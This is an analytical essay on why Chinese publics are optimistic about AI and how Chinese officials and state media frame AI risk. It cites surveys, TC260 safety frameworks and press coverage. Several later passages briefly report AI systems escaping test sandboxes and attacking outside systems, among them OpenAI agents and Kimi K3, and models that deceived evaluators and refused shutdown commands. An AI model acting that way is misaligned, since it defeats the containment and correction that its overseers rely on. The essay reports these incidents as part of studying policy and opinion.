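If trust in the state keeps people calm, they should accept that uncontrolled AI would be dangerous, doubt that anyone will let it get out of control, and want the government to make the rules. This roughly matches the surveys by Jungherr and colleagues and by Lundgren and Tallberg. People in China accepted that unchecked AI could be dangerous and strongly favoured government regulation, but they saw less risk than other publics of losing control over their lives. Economic growth and daily use of AI could explain why people expect benefits,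 but neither gives a reason to expect this combination of views.

Trust in the government explains why Chinese people are calm about AI better than it explains why they are excited about it. Similarly, confidence in a medicines regulator makes a new drug seem safer, but it does not make a healthy person want to take it. People can also trust AI without relying much on the state. Brazilians, for example, trust AI much more than Americans do, but they slightly prefer to have companies rather than governments write the rules.

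Trust in the government and trust in technology may also share a cause. A family that grew richer over thirty years may credit both the Party and technology, and a respondent who is careful with pollsters may praise both. To isolate the effect of trust in the government, a researcher would need to measure that trust indirectly and compare people in China who have similar incomes and histories but different levels of it.

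Confidence in the state also has limits, as people may trust it to deal with any disaster but still not follow its advice. In early 2026 thousands of people in China queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's behalf. Qian points out that people rushed to install it despite repeated government warnings about its security risks.

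Many people also seem to doubt that the state will protect their jobs. After a court in Hangzhou ruled that adopting AI did not justify dismissing a worker, state media said the decision gave workers "peace of mind". ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* found many users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu unconvinced. Employers can often avoid formal dismissals by using short-term contracts or not replacing people who leave. People who post on Zhihu may be unusually critical, but their comments show that people who trust the state to control AI may still doubt its ability to restrain employers.

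### Are machines less alien in Chinese culture?

The Straits Times and Liang Fang of Concordia AI both link Chinese calm to a tradition that treats AI as part of nature. If that tradition explains Chinese optimism, societies that share it should be similarly optimistic, and societies without it should usually be more fearful.

A society can be optimistic about AI without Chinese philosophy. More than two-thirds of people in Nigeria and Israel told Gallup that AI would mostly make daily life better. In Ipsos's online polls, Indonesians were about as excited about AI as people in China, and Thais were relatively hopeful about its effect on jobs. None of these countries' main traditions come from China. The online polls probably overstate excitement in Indonesia, but they may overstate it in China too.

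These comparisons make an explanation that applies only to China less plausible. They do not establish that growth is the cause instead, because Nigeria's incomes have not risen as China's have.

Taiwan is a closer comparison because it shares a written language and many traditions with the mainland but has a different government. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, people in both places were more hopeful than people in the other seven places surveyed that AI would help with existential threats. But people in Taiwan were about as worried as Germans about losing control over their lives, while people on the mainland were much less worried. A shared culture or a shared experience of rapid growth might help explain the hope. Shared culture does little to explain why people on the mainland seem less afraid. Trust in their government or caution in answering the survey could explain that.

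South Korea shares some of these traditions, but internet users there are more likely than those in China to think AI might replace their jobs.

### "Every bus is the last bus"

Qian argues that outsiders have misread Chinese enthusiasm for AI and that much of it is fear. Her explanation begins with the market reforms of the 1990s. In 1997 the government decided to keep the most important state enterprises and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. More than 24 million people had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. The northeastern province of Liaoning was laying off nearly 1,700 people a day, and half of the 300,000 industrial workers in one district of its capital, Shenyang, lost their jobs.

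These layoffs were called *xiagang* (下岗), literally "stepping down from the post". Workers lost more than their wages, because their work unit had also provided housing, medical care, schools and pensions. The government opened re-employment centres and offered allowances, training and tax breaks, but the money was often too little or never arrived. Foreign companies wanted young graduates or cheaper migrants from the countryside, not factory workers in their forties and fifties.

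At the same time, people on the southern coast were getting rich. Their success made it easy to think that anyone who stayed poor was lazy or unskilled, and officials increasingly encouraged people to improve themselves. The workers had also been unable to stop the reforms. Many people concluded that they should change themselves before events forced them to.

Qian calls this attitude the "last bus" mentality, the anthropologist Xiang Biao's term for the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will never get another. She argues that it spread from the northeast to other regions and classes, and that people then applied it to one new thing after another. Around 2000 they feared missing out on English, and crowds filled stadiums to shout English phrases. In the late 2010s they feared missing out on computer programming. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on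 AI, and in 2026 people queued for OpenClaw.

If Qian is right, many survey questions cannot distinguish excitement from resignation. A Chinese parent might have called English "beneficial" in 2001 because it stood for the future, even if her daughter never used it. Similarly, people may say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks because they think nobody can risk missing out on it. Or they may mean that AI is good for the country, while accepting that it will hurt some individuals. Qian quotes an economist who compared the reforms of 1998 to major surgery without which the patient would have died. She also cites a survey in which 95 per cent were willing to accept AI but 49 per cent believed it would replace jobs.

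Qian thinks that many people, especially those who did well in the 1990s, really do like the technology, but that the same person can be both enthusiastic and afraid. She therefore doubts that public optimism gives China a strategic advantage over the United States, since frightened people may rush into things that the government does not want.

Layoffs alone cannot explain this attitude, because American factory towns also lost their industries and Americans are among the most pessimistic about AI. Qian argues that Americans still believe they can steer or stop the change, while Chinese workers in the 1990s could not. Her argument depends on people feeling powerless, and Edelman's poll supports that part of it. About three-quarters of its Chinese respondents both trusted AI and felt that it was being forced on them.

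Another result from the same poll is harder for her to explain. Chinese respondents were only about half as likely as Americans to expect generative AI to leave people like them behind. If fear of being left behind were the main cause of Chinese enthusiasm, the Chinese figure should be higher. Some respondents may have felt safe because they had already started using AI, which would fit her argument. But Ipsos also found that 83 per cent of people in China found AI products exciting, which is hard to explain by resignation, since people can accept something as necessary without being excited by it.

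Qian's historical explanation also has to account for people too young to remember the layoffs. A 25-year-old in 2026 was born after the worst of them. Young people may have learned the lesson from their parents or from competition at school, but people in Singapore are also optimistic about AI, and they had no comparable experience. The evidence for Qian's claim that fear and enthusiasm coexist in China is stronger than the evidence for her explanation of the enthusiasm.

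### Jobs and the young

Polls on jobs give a rough idea of how much anxiety there is. The answers vary a great deal with the wording:

| What respondents in China said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI will lead to fewer jobs | under 10% | University College London |
| Concerned about AI displacing jobs, 2025 | 39% | Wei |
| AI will replace jobs | 49% | Asterisk |
| AI might replace my job | about 50% | S&P Global |

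More people expect AI to replace jobs than say they are worried or concerned about it. This would fit Qian's argument, but also a belief that other work will be available. Citi found that most Chinese chatbot users were both anxious about their jobs and hopeful about earning money from AI. People probably answer these questions more candidly than questions about politics because, as Lawfare notes, they can express worries about job losses in public in China, even though open protest against AI would be difficult.

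Wei reports that concern about job displacement had fallen from 60.5 per cent to 39 per cent by 2025. Since then there have been signs of growing worry. For *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan asked influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven risks by how much they worried about each over the coming decade. Jobs came sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026. The groups were small, and Sheehan compares the exercise to a focus group. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* also reports growing anxiety about AI in Chinese internet searches.

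Young Americans sound more alarmed about AI than young Chinese, who also seem to have good reason to worry about jobs. Qian puts youth unemployment in China at close to 17 per cent, and *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) gives 18.9 per cent. The rate usually rises in summer, when graduates start looking for work, so the two figures may refer to different months. Wei cites a 2025 Harvard poll in which 59 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, and a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Generation Z workers thought the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits, up 11 points in a year. S&P Global found that Americans under 35 were more likely than older Americans to think they could lose their jobs to AI.

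High unemployment therefore does not automatically make people afraid of AI. Young people in China may blame their difficulties on a weak economy, or blame universities for producing more graduates than there are suitable jobs. Some see AI as a way out. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* describes ten professionals in their twenties who gathered one evening in a friend's living room in Hangzhou to learn to build websites and apps with AI. They wanted to avoid the rat race at big technology companies, and some called themselves "one-person companies".

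The Wire China (2026) interviewed a woman who turned down a $6,000 quote for a website and built it herself in three days with a $50 AI coding service. She called this "quite a cruel time" because people had to make so many adjustments, but "a golden era" for her.

Chinese workers may also be calmer because they have seen fewer layoffs. The Wire China reports that China has had no waves of job cuts like the recent ones at large American companies, and that urban unemployment has stayed at around 5 per cent. Low wages may offer some protection too. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up accelerator's Vietnamese operations, told Cave that people in Vietnam were mostly excited because their labour could still compete with AI agents on cost. If either explanation is right, Chinese optimism should fall once companies start laying off large numbers of people to replace them with AI. If Qian is right,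 layoffs would probably lead even more people to sign up for AI courses.

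## What do the Chinese state and media tell the public about AI risk?

Much of what people in China hear about AI risk comes from the government, which many of them trust to manage that risk. Officials say AI is useful, it could get out of control, and the state is taking precautions. Since 2024 they have described loss of control more often and in more detail. But the most alarming passages are in technical documents, and some short news items about those documents omit those passages.

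### From an ethics committee to Xi Jinping

In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry issued six ethical norms for AI, one of which was that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan calls the norms soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi Jinping repeated the norm on human control in almost the same words in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. At Davos three months later, Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

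The July 2024 call for oversight of AI safety came from the Third Plenum, a meeting where Party leaders set economic and social policy for the next several years. Sheehan found that an opinion article in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, came closer to naming frontier risks than the official explainer. Its author stressed the risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology".

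Technical officials were more explicit. TC260, the standards committee, published its first AI safety framework in September 2024 and raised the possibility of AI that copies itself and seeks power. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the framework also includes the risk that AI might become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, describes a possible sudden "leap" in intelligence before the AI starts to acquire resources. It also adds a principle of preventing loss of control. In a commentary reported by China Daily, cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing said this principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

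In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the second framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. However, the frameworks are guidance that companies do not have to follow. In *AI Policy in China*, Ng sorts Chinese policy into layers from binding regulations to voluntary standards, and the frameworks belong near the voluntary end.

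The top leaders began to use similar language in 2026. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati writes that Xi warned of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, though he was discussing future technologies in general. OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026) reports that Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation. The OECD text is a machine-written summary, so it's weak evidence of his exact words.

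Xi then spoke at WAIC in July. In the official English version, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), the phrase "loss of control" appears once, near the end. Xi said more about remedies, including new laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' speeches, if they mentioned it at all. She thinks officials saw the dangers of the most capable models as distant while Chinese models lagged behind. As Chinese models catch up, she argues, leaders also have more reason to show foreigners that they have the same concerns.

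### The warnings of September 2026

Several state bodies described AI's dangers to the public in the first half of September 2026, but they disagreed about how much emphasis to give loss of control.

On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, listed five AI risks at a press conference. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that the second concerned frontier models that had bypassed their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them, and got into outside systems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* put "loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" in its headline about the warning. The biological risk in the Global Times account is milder than that headline suggests, as Wang said AI had made it easier to enter fields such as genetics,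 which could lead to more breaches of research ethics.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September in the regulator's magazine and on its WeChat account. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises the six AI risks he lists. The first is that hostile forces will use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and undermine the political system. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, notes that he doesn't mention human extinction. EuroZprávy, a Czech site summarising a CNN report, says he did warn of losing operational control, but this is not one of his six headings. The nearest is the fifth, social governance, which according to the Hong Kong news service etnet covers opaque algorithms and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for decisions a system makes by itself.

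The next day TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which asks whether AI could improve itself faster than humans can control it. OhmyNews reports that the body of the document discusses models that deceived their evaluators and refused shutdown commands. The framework also classes supply-chain disruption from other countries' export controls as an "inherent" safety risk of AI.

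| Who | What comes first | Where loss of control comes | What is said about foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, internet regulator | Flaws in the technology, such as opaque algorithms | Second of five risks | Some countries pursue "technological hegemony" (fifth risk) |
| Chen, state security | Political security | Not among the six headings | American models threaten China's infrastructure (second); some countries monopolise the technology (fourth) |
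| TC260, Framework 3.0 | Automated cyberattacks | Last danger in the foreword; last of five principles | Export controls are an inherent risk |

The differences arise partly because a security minister's job is to look for enemies and a technical committee's is to look for technical faults. There is no sign that the state has a single message on AI risk beyond the general promise that AI will stay "controllable".

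### What do officials mean by loss of control?

Officials and state newspapers have used the idea of 失控 ("loss of control") for at least four situations:

- **AI seeks power over people.** This is the scenario in the 2024 and 2025 frameworks, and it is close to what Western researchers mean by the term.
- **A model breaks out of a test.** Wang used recent cases of this kind as evidence that advanced models might get out of control.
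- **An AI agent misbehaves at work.** In May 2026 the internet regulator and two other agencies issued a policy on agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that they named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must be able to detect and block improper behaviour and recover from it. An agent that orders 10,000 chairs for an office of ten would count, though it has no wish to escape.
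- **Dangerous knowledge spreads.** China Daily says that the framework lists a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here the problem is misuse by people.

When Xi says that China must prevent loss of control, he could mean any of these. Arcesati told DigiChina it was not clear that China's leaders were worried about misaligned AI. She found one hint of such worry in Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks", where "inherent" could refer to flaws in how models are designed.

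This hint is weaker than it looks, because TC260 was already using both terms to sort risks. TC260's first framework covered inherent risks, and its second added secondary ones such as effects on jobs, according to OhmyNews. Xi's speechwriters may have borrowed these categories. If so, "inherent" has a very broad meaning, since TC260 now includes foreign export controls under it. Another reason for doubt is that Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts near the regulators told him that "safety" meant security and control of information.

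But good evidence also suggests that some officials have misaligned AI in mind. An AI that gathers resources and competes with humans for control is misaligned by any ordinary definition, as is a model that refuses to shut down. China Daily adds that the framework's principles for trustworthy AI require "value alignment", though in China this may include alignment with the Party's values.

In July 2026 the state newspaper Economic Daily, in an article on Xinhua's website, quoted Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry. He said AI agents had extended the risk from technical failure to "loss of control over decisions", because they might act in ways people don't expect, with unpredictable results. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, thinks Xi's categories of AI risk overlap with Western worries about misalignment and misuse. Her co-author Paul Triolo reports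 that a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

The documents show that China's technical officials have considered AI that resists human control, and have told the public so. It is plausible that Xi shares this concern, since an expert who briefed the Politburo in 2025 has publicly warned about it, but this is only an inference. Officials seem to focus mostly on more immediate problems. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents that deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems.

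### "Speed and stability"

The same officials encourage people to use AI. In his WAIC speech, Xi advised other countries on innovation first and risk second. He praised the "AI Plus" initiative, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, and said the core industries of the smart economy were worth at least a trillion yuan. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability". In a document about safety, TC260 likewise calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

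Sheehan quotes an old Party saying that shows how the two messages fit together: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Someone who accepts this will see a pause in AI development as a danger. The official message therefore differs from that of American company heads who say AI is so dangerous that the industry should slow down.

Companies also promote AI to the public. Samm Sacks, a researcher who attended WAIC, told DigiChina that officials and academics gave speeches in one building while crowds visited an exhibition hall across the street. Visitors could easily have spent a day there without hearing about loss of control. Some companies handed out cold water to visitors who followed them on WeChat, and Moonshot AI offered its followers on the social media app RedNote a chance to win free use of its models. In a nearby food court, an elderly woman posed for a photograph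 with a boxing robot.

A company that sells protection can also make AI sound dangerous in its publicity. Zhao made his remarks at a security conference whose chairman, Zhou Hongyi, founded the cybersecurity company 360. Zhou said that Anthropic's Mythos model had made finding software flaws a hundred times faster, at less than a thousandth of the cost, and that China needed its own tools for finding them. The Economic Daily article also predicted growth in the Chinese cybersecurity market and mentioned 360's training schemes.

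### How a warning gets lost

Framework 3.0 is a good example of what can happen to an official warning on its way to the public:

1. In the foreword, TC260 wrote that AI was beginning to improve itself and that people should be vigilant about whether its development would exceed their control.
2. The regulator announced the framework on its WeChat account. On the same evening 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) carried the announcement on the website of Xinhua, the state news agency. It said that the drafters had updated the risks and the countermeasures, and did not mention self-improvement or loss of control.
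3. A day later 千龙网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), on a Beijing news portal, repeated the same text and credited it to a city newspaper.
4. On 17 September 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) carried an explanation from state television's news app. The experts in it discussed contaminated training data, back doors in open-source software and companies' duty to test their products. They said nothing about AI escaping control.

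The news items were accurate, and most of the framework does concern the matters they covered. But people who read only those items would have learned that the government had improved its safety guidance, without learning that the framework also raises the question of whether AI might outpace humanity.

The state published the warning in the framework, which anyone can read in Chinese or English. State outlets sometimes include such passages, as China Daily did in its report on Hong and human survival. Editors who left the warning out may have thought that companies' duties were more useful to their readers than speculation about the future.

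Coverage of Xi's speech also tended to emphasise opportunity and cooperation. State television's current-affairs programme introduced the speech as an account of AI's "immense opportunities and governance challenges" and of China's solutions, according to CGAIG's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026). The newsletter AI Under Heaven notes that a People's Daily column repeated Xi's call for a "symphony" of global cooperation. A Global Times editorial, *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026), said in the rest of its headline that the world looks to China for solutions.

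### Xinhua explains Chinese optimism

Framing, the choice of which facts and causes to present, can mislead without any false statement. In a short item with a video on 6 September 2026, Xinhua asked why Chinese people were more optimistic about AI. It cited an unnamed survey in which 69 per cent saw more benefits than risks, and attributed the optimism to practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change.

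The question presupposes the optimism, so readers have no reason to ask how many people do not share it. An editor could have used the same survey to report that nearly a third of Chinese respondents did not say the benefits were greater. All three suggested reasons reflect well on China, and the one about legal safeguards gives the government some of the credit. Xinhua could also have mentioned that people fear being left behind, that online surveys miss much of the countryside, or that the press rarely criticises national policy.

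However, the item was in English and came from Xinhua's global service. It shows how the state presents Chinese opinion to foreigners, and is only indirect evidence of what the state tells people at home.

### Escaped agents and American alarm

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a library of AI models. Six weeks later, Global Times reported Wang as saying that incidents at "several tech giants" showed the risk of advanced models losing control. She seems to have been referring to this attack, among others. The newspaper named neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, and did not use the attack to mock American companies. Its report shows that a state newspaper was willing to present such incidents as a warning about AI itself, though one report of one official's remarks cannot show how Chinese media in general covered the attack.

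The vague wording may have been convenient, since a more detailed account would have had to either include a Chinese model or leave it out. According to Reuters, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

Chinese state media have also reported American researchers' fear of extinction. On 10 September the website of Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper, carried a Global Times report under a headline about a "doomsday warning". *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the report's opening, which says that three Anthropic researchers thought out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade but did not describe the threat as imminent. The translated passage does not question the researchers' motives.

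Four days later, China Daily was much more hostile and attacked the American campaign for a slowdown. By then the head of Anthropic had published his essay, in which he also asked for tighter controls on chips for China. This may explain the difference in tone, because it is easier to report neutrally on researchers who say they are frightened than on a rival company that wants China to have fewer chips. But the two articles also came from different newspapers, and China Daily writes mainly for foreigners.

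The Foreign Ministry was more diplomatic. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 15 September to the American warnings by calling for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He did not accept the Americans' remedy, saying instead that no country or company could find the solution alone and that the United Nations should take the lead.

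State outlets print warnings that AI could cause human extinction, so the subject is not taboo. Users can also discuss it with Chinese chatbots. Cowhig reports an answer from DeepSeek with doubts about whether anyone could make AI kind to humans by instilling filial piety in it.

It is harder to know what censors remove. The standards for chatbots forbid criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, and similar limits apply to the press. Censors are therefore probably less likely to remove a post saying that AI might escape human control than one saying that the Party is too reckless to prevent it. This is an inference from the general rules, and a study of deleted posts would be a better test.

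### Who is missing from the debate

Americans often hear about AI risk from insiders who have fallen out with their employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and said neither company was acting responsibly. Cowhig quotes a *New York Times* report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed July's letter asking the American government to slow AI development. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to PTI.

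Politicians and campaigners keep the public debate about AI risk going. OhmyNews reports that Congress is discussing audits of developers, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. In Europe, the campaign group PauseAI has organised street protests, and the European Parliament debated its AI law in public for months.

China seems to have little whistle-blowing or public debate about AI risk. Actualno, summarising CNN, reports that whistle-blowing is routine in America, while China's one-party state can set its agenda without facing open criticism. EuroZprávy adds that Chinese regulators deal with companies largely in private, and that public debate and academic calls for a slowdown are absent.

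That last claim goes too far, since Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 pause letter. Beijing also has organisations outside the state that work on AI risk, including Concordia AI, but they publish research and advise people instead of organising protests. China's legislature discusses AI too, and Cowhig has translated a lecture on it given to the National People's Congress in 2024. But a lecture gives lawmakers one expert's opinion, whereas at a public hearing they can question a company's chief executive and then hear a former employee disagree with him.

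These differences could affect opinion even if both publics received the same facts. A warning about AI is harder to ignore when a researcher has given up a well-paid job to make it. Chinese officials who describe a danger usually also describe what the government is doing about it, which may well reassure their audience.

Campaigns in the United States may have grown because Americans were already worried, rather than causing that worry, and Chinese campaigners might attract few supporters even if the authorities left them alone.

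### Whose AI is dangerous?

Rivalry with the United States has become part of the official account of AI risk. Xi called for AI to stay under human control and, in the same paragraph, asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", China's usual complaint about American trade restrictions. OhmyNews reports that TC260's principles for trustworthy AI include a right not to take sides. Wang accused some countries of publishing misleading tests to discredit other countries' models.

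If readers believe Wang, they have a reason to dismiss foreign evidence before seeing it. For example, if a British laboratory reports that a Chinese model escaped from its sandbox, they may suspect a political motive even if the test was sound. According to Minval Politika, people in China's technology industry and media who already distrust American warnings call them "fear marketing".

Rivalry can also make some AI seem dangerous. Chen told readers that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's essential infrastructure, which may have made them more afraid of AI in American hands. They could therefore be confident about Chinese AI but alarmed about foreign AI. Most polls would not show this because their questions are about "AI" in general.

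There is clear evidence that officials and newspapers have linked AI risk to American conduct, but much less that this has changed public opinion. The surveys by Ipsos, Edelman and others do not isolate the effect of the media. The Chinese public was already far more optimistic about AI than the American public in late 2021, before Chinese officials said much about AI escaping control, so their recent reassurances cannot have created the gap. By spring 2025, the share of Chinese people who saw more benefits than drawbacks had risen by nine points, although TC260 had warned about power-seeking AI the previous September, so either few people noticed the warning or those who did were not put off.

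An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either TC260's foreword or the Xinhua notice about the same document, then ask them how likely AI is to escape human control. To test the effect of rivalry, they could show all respondents the same warning, attributing it to Andrew Yao for half of them and to Anthropic for the rest.
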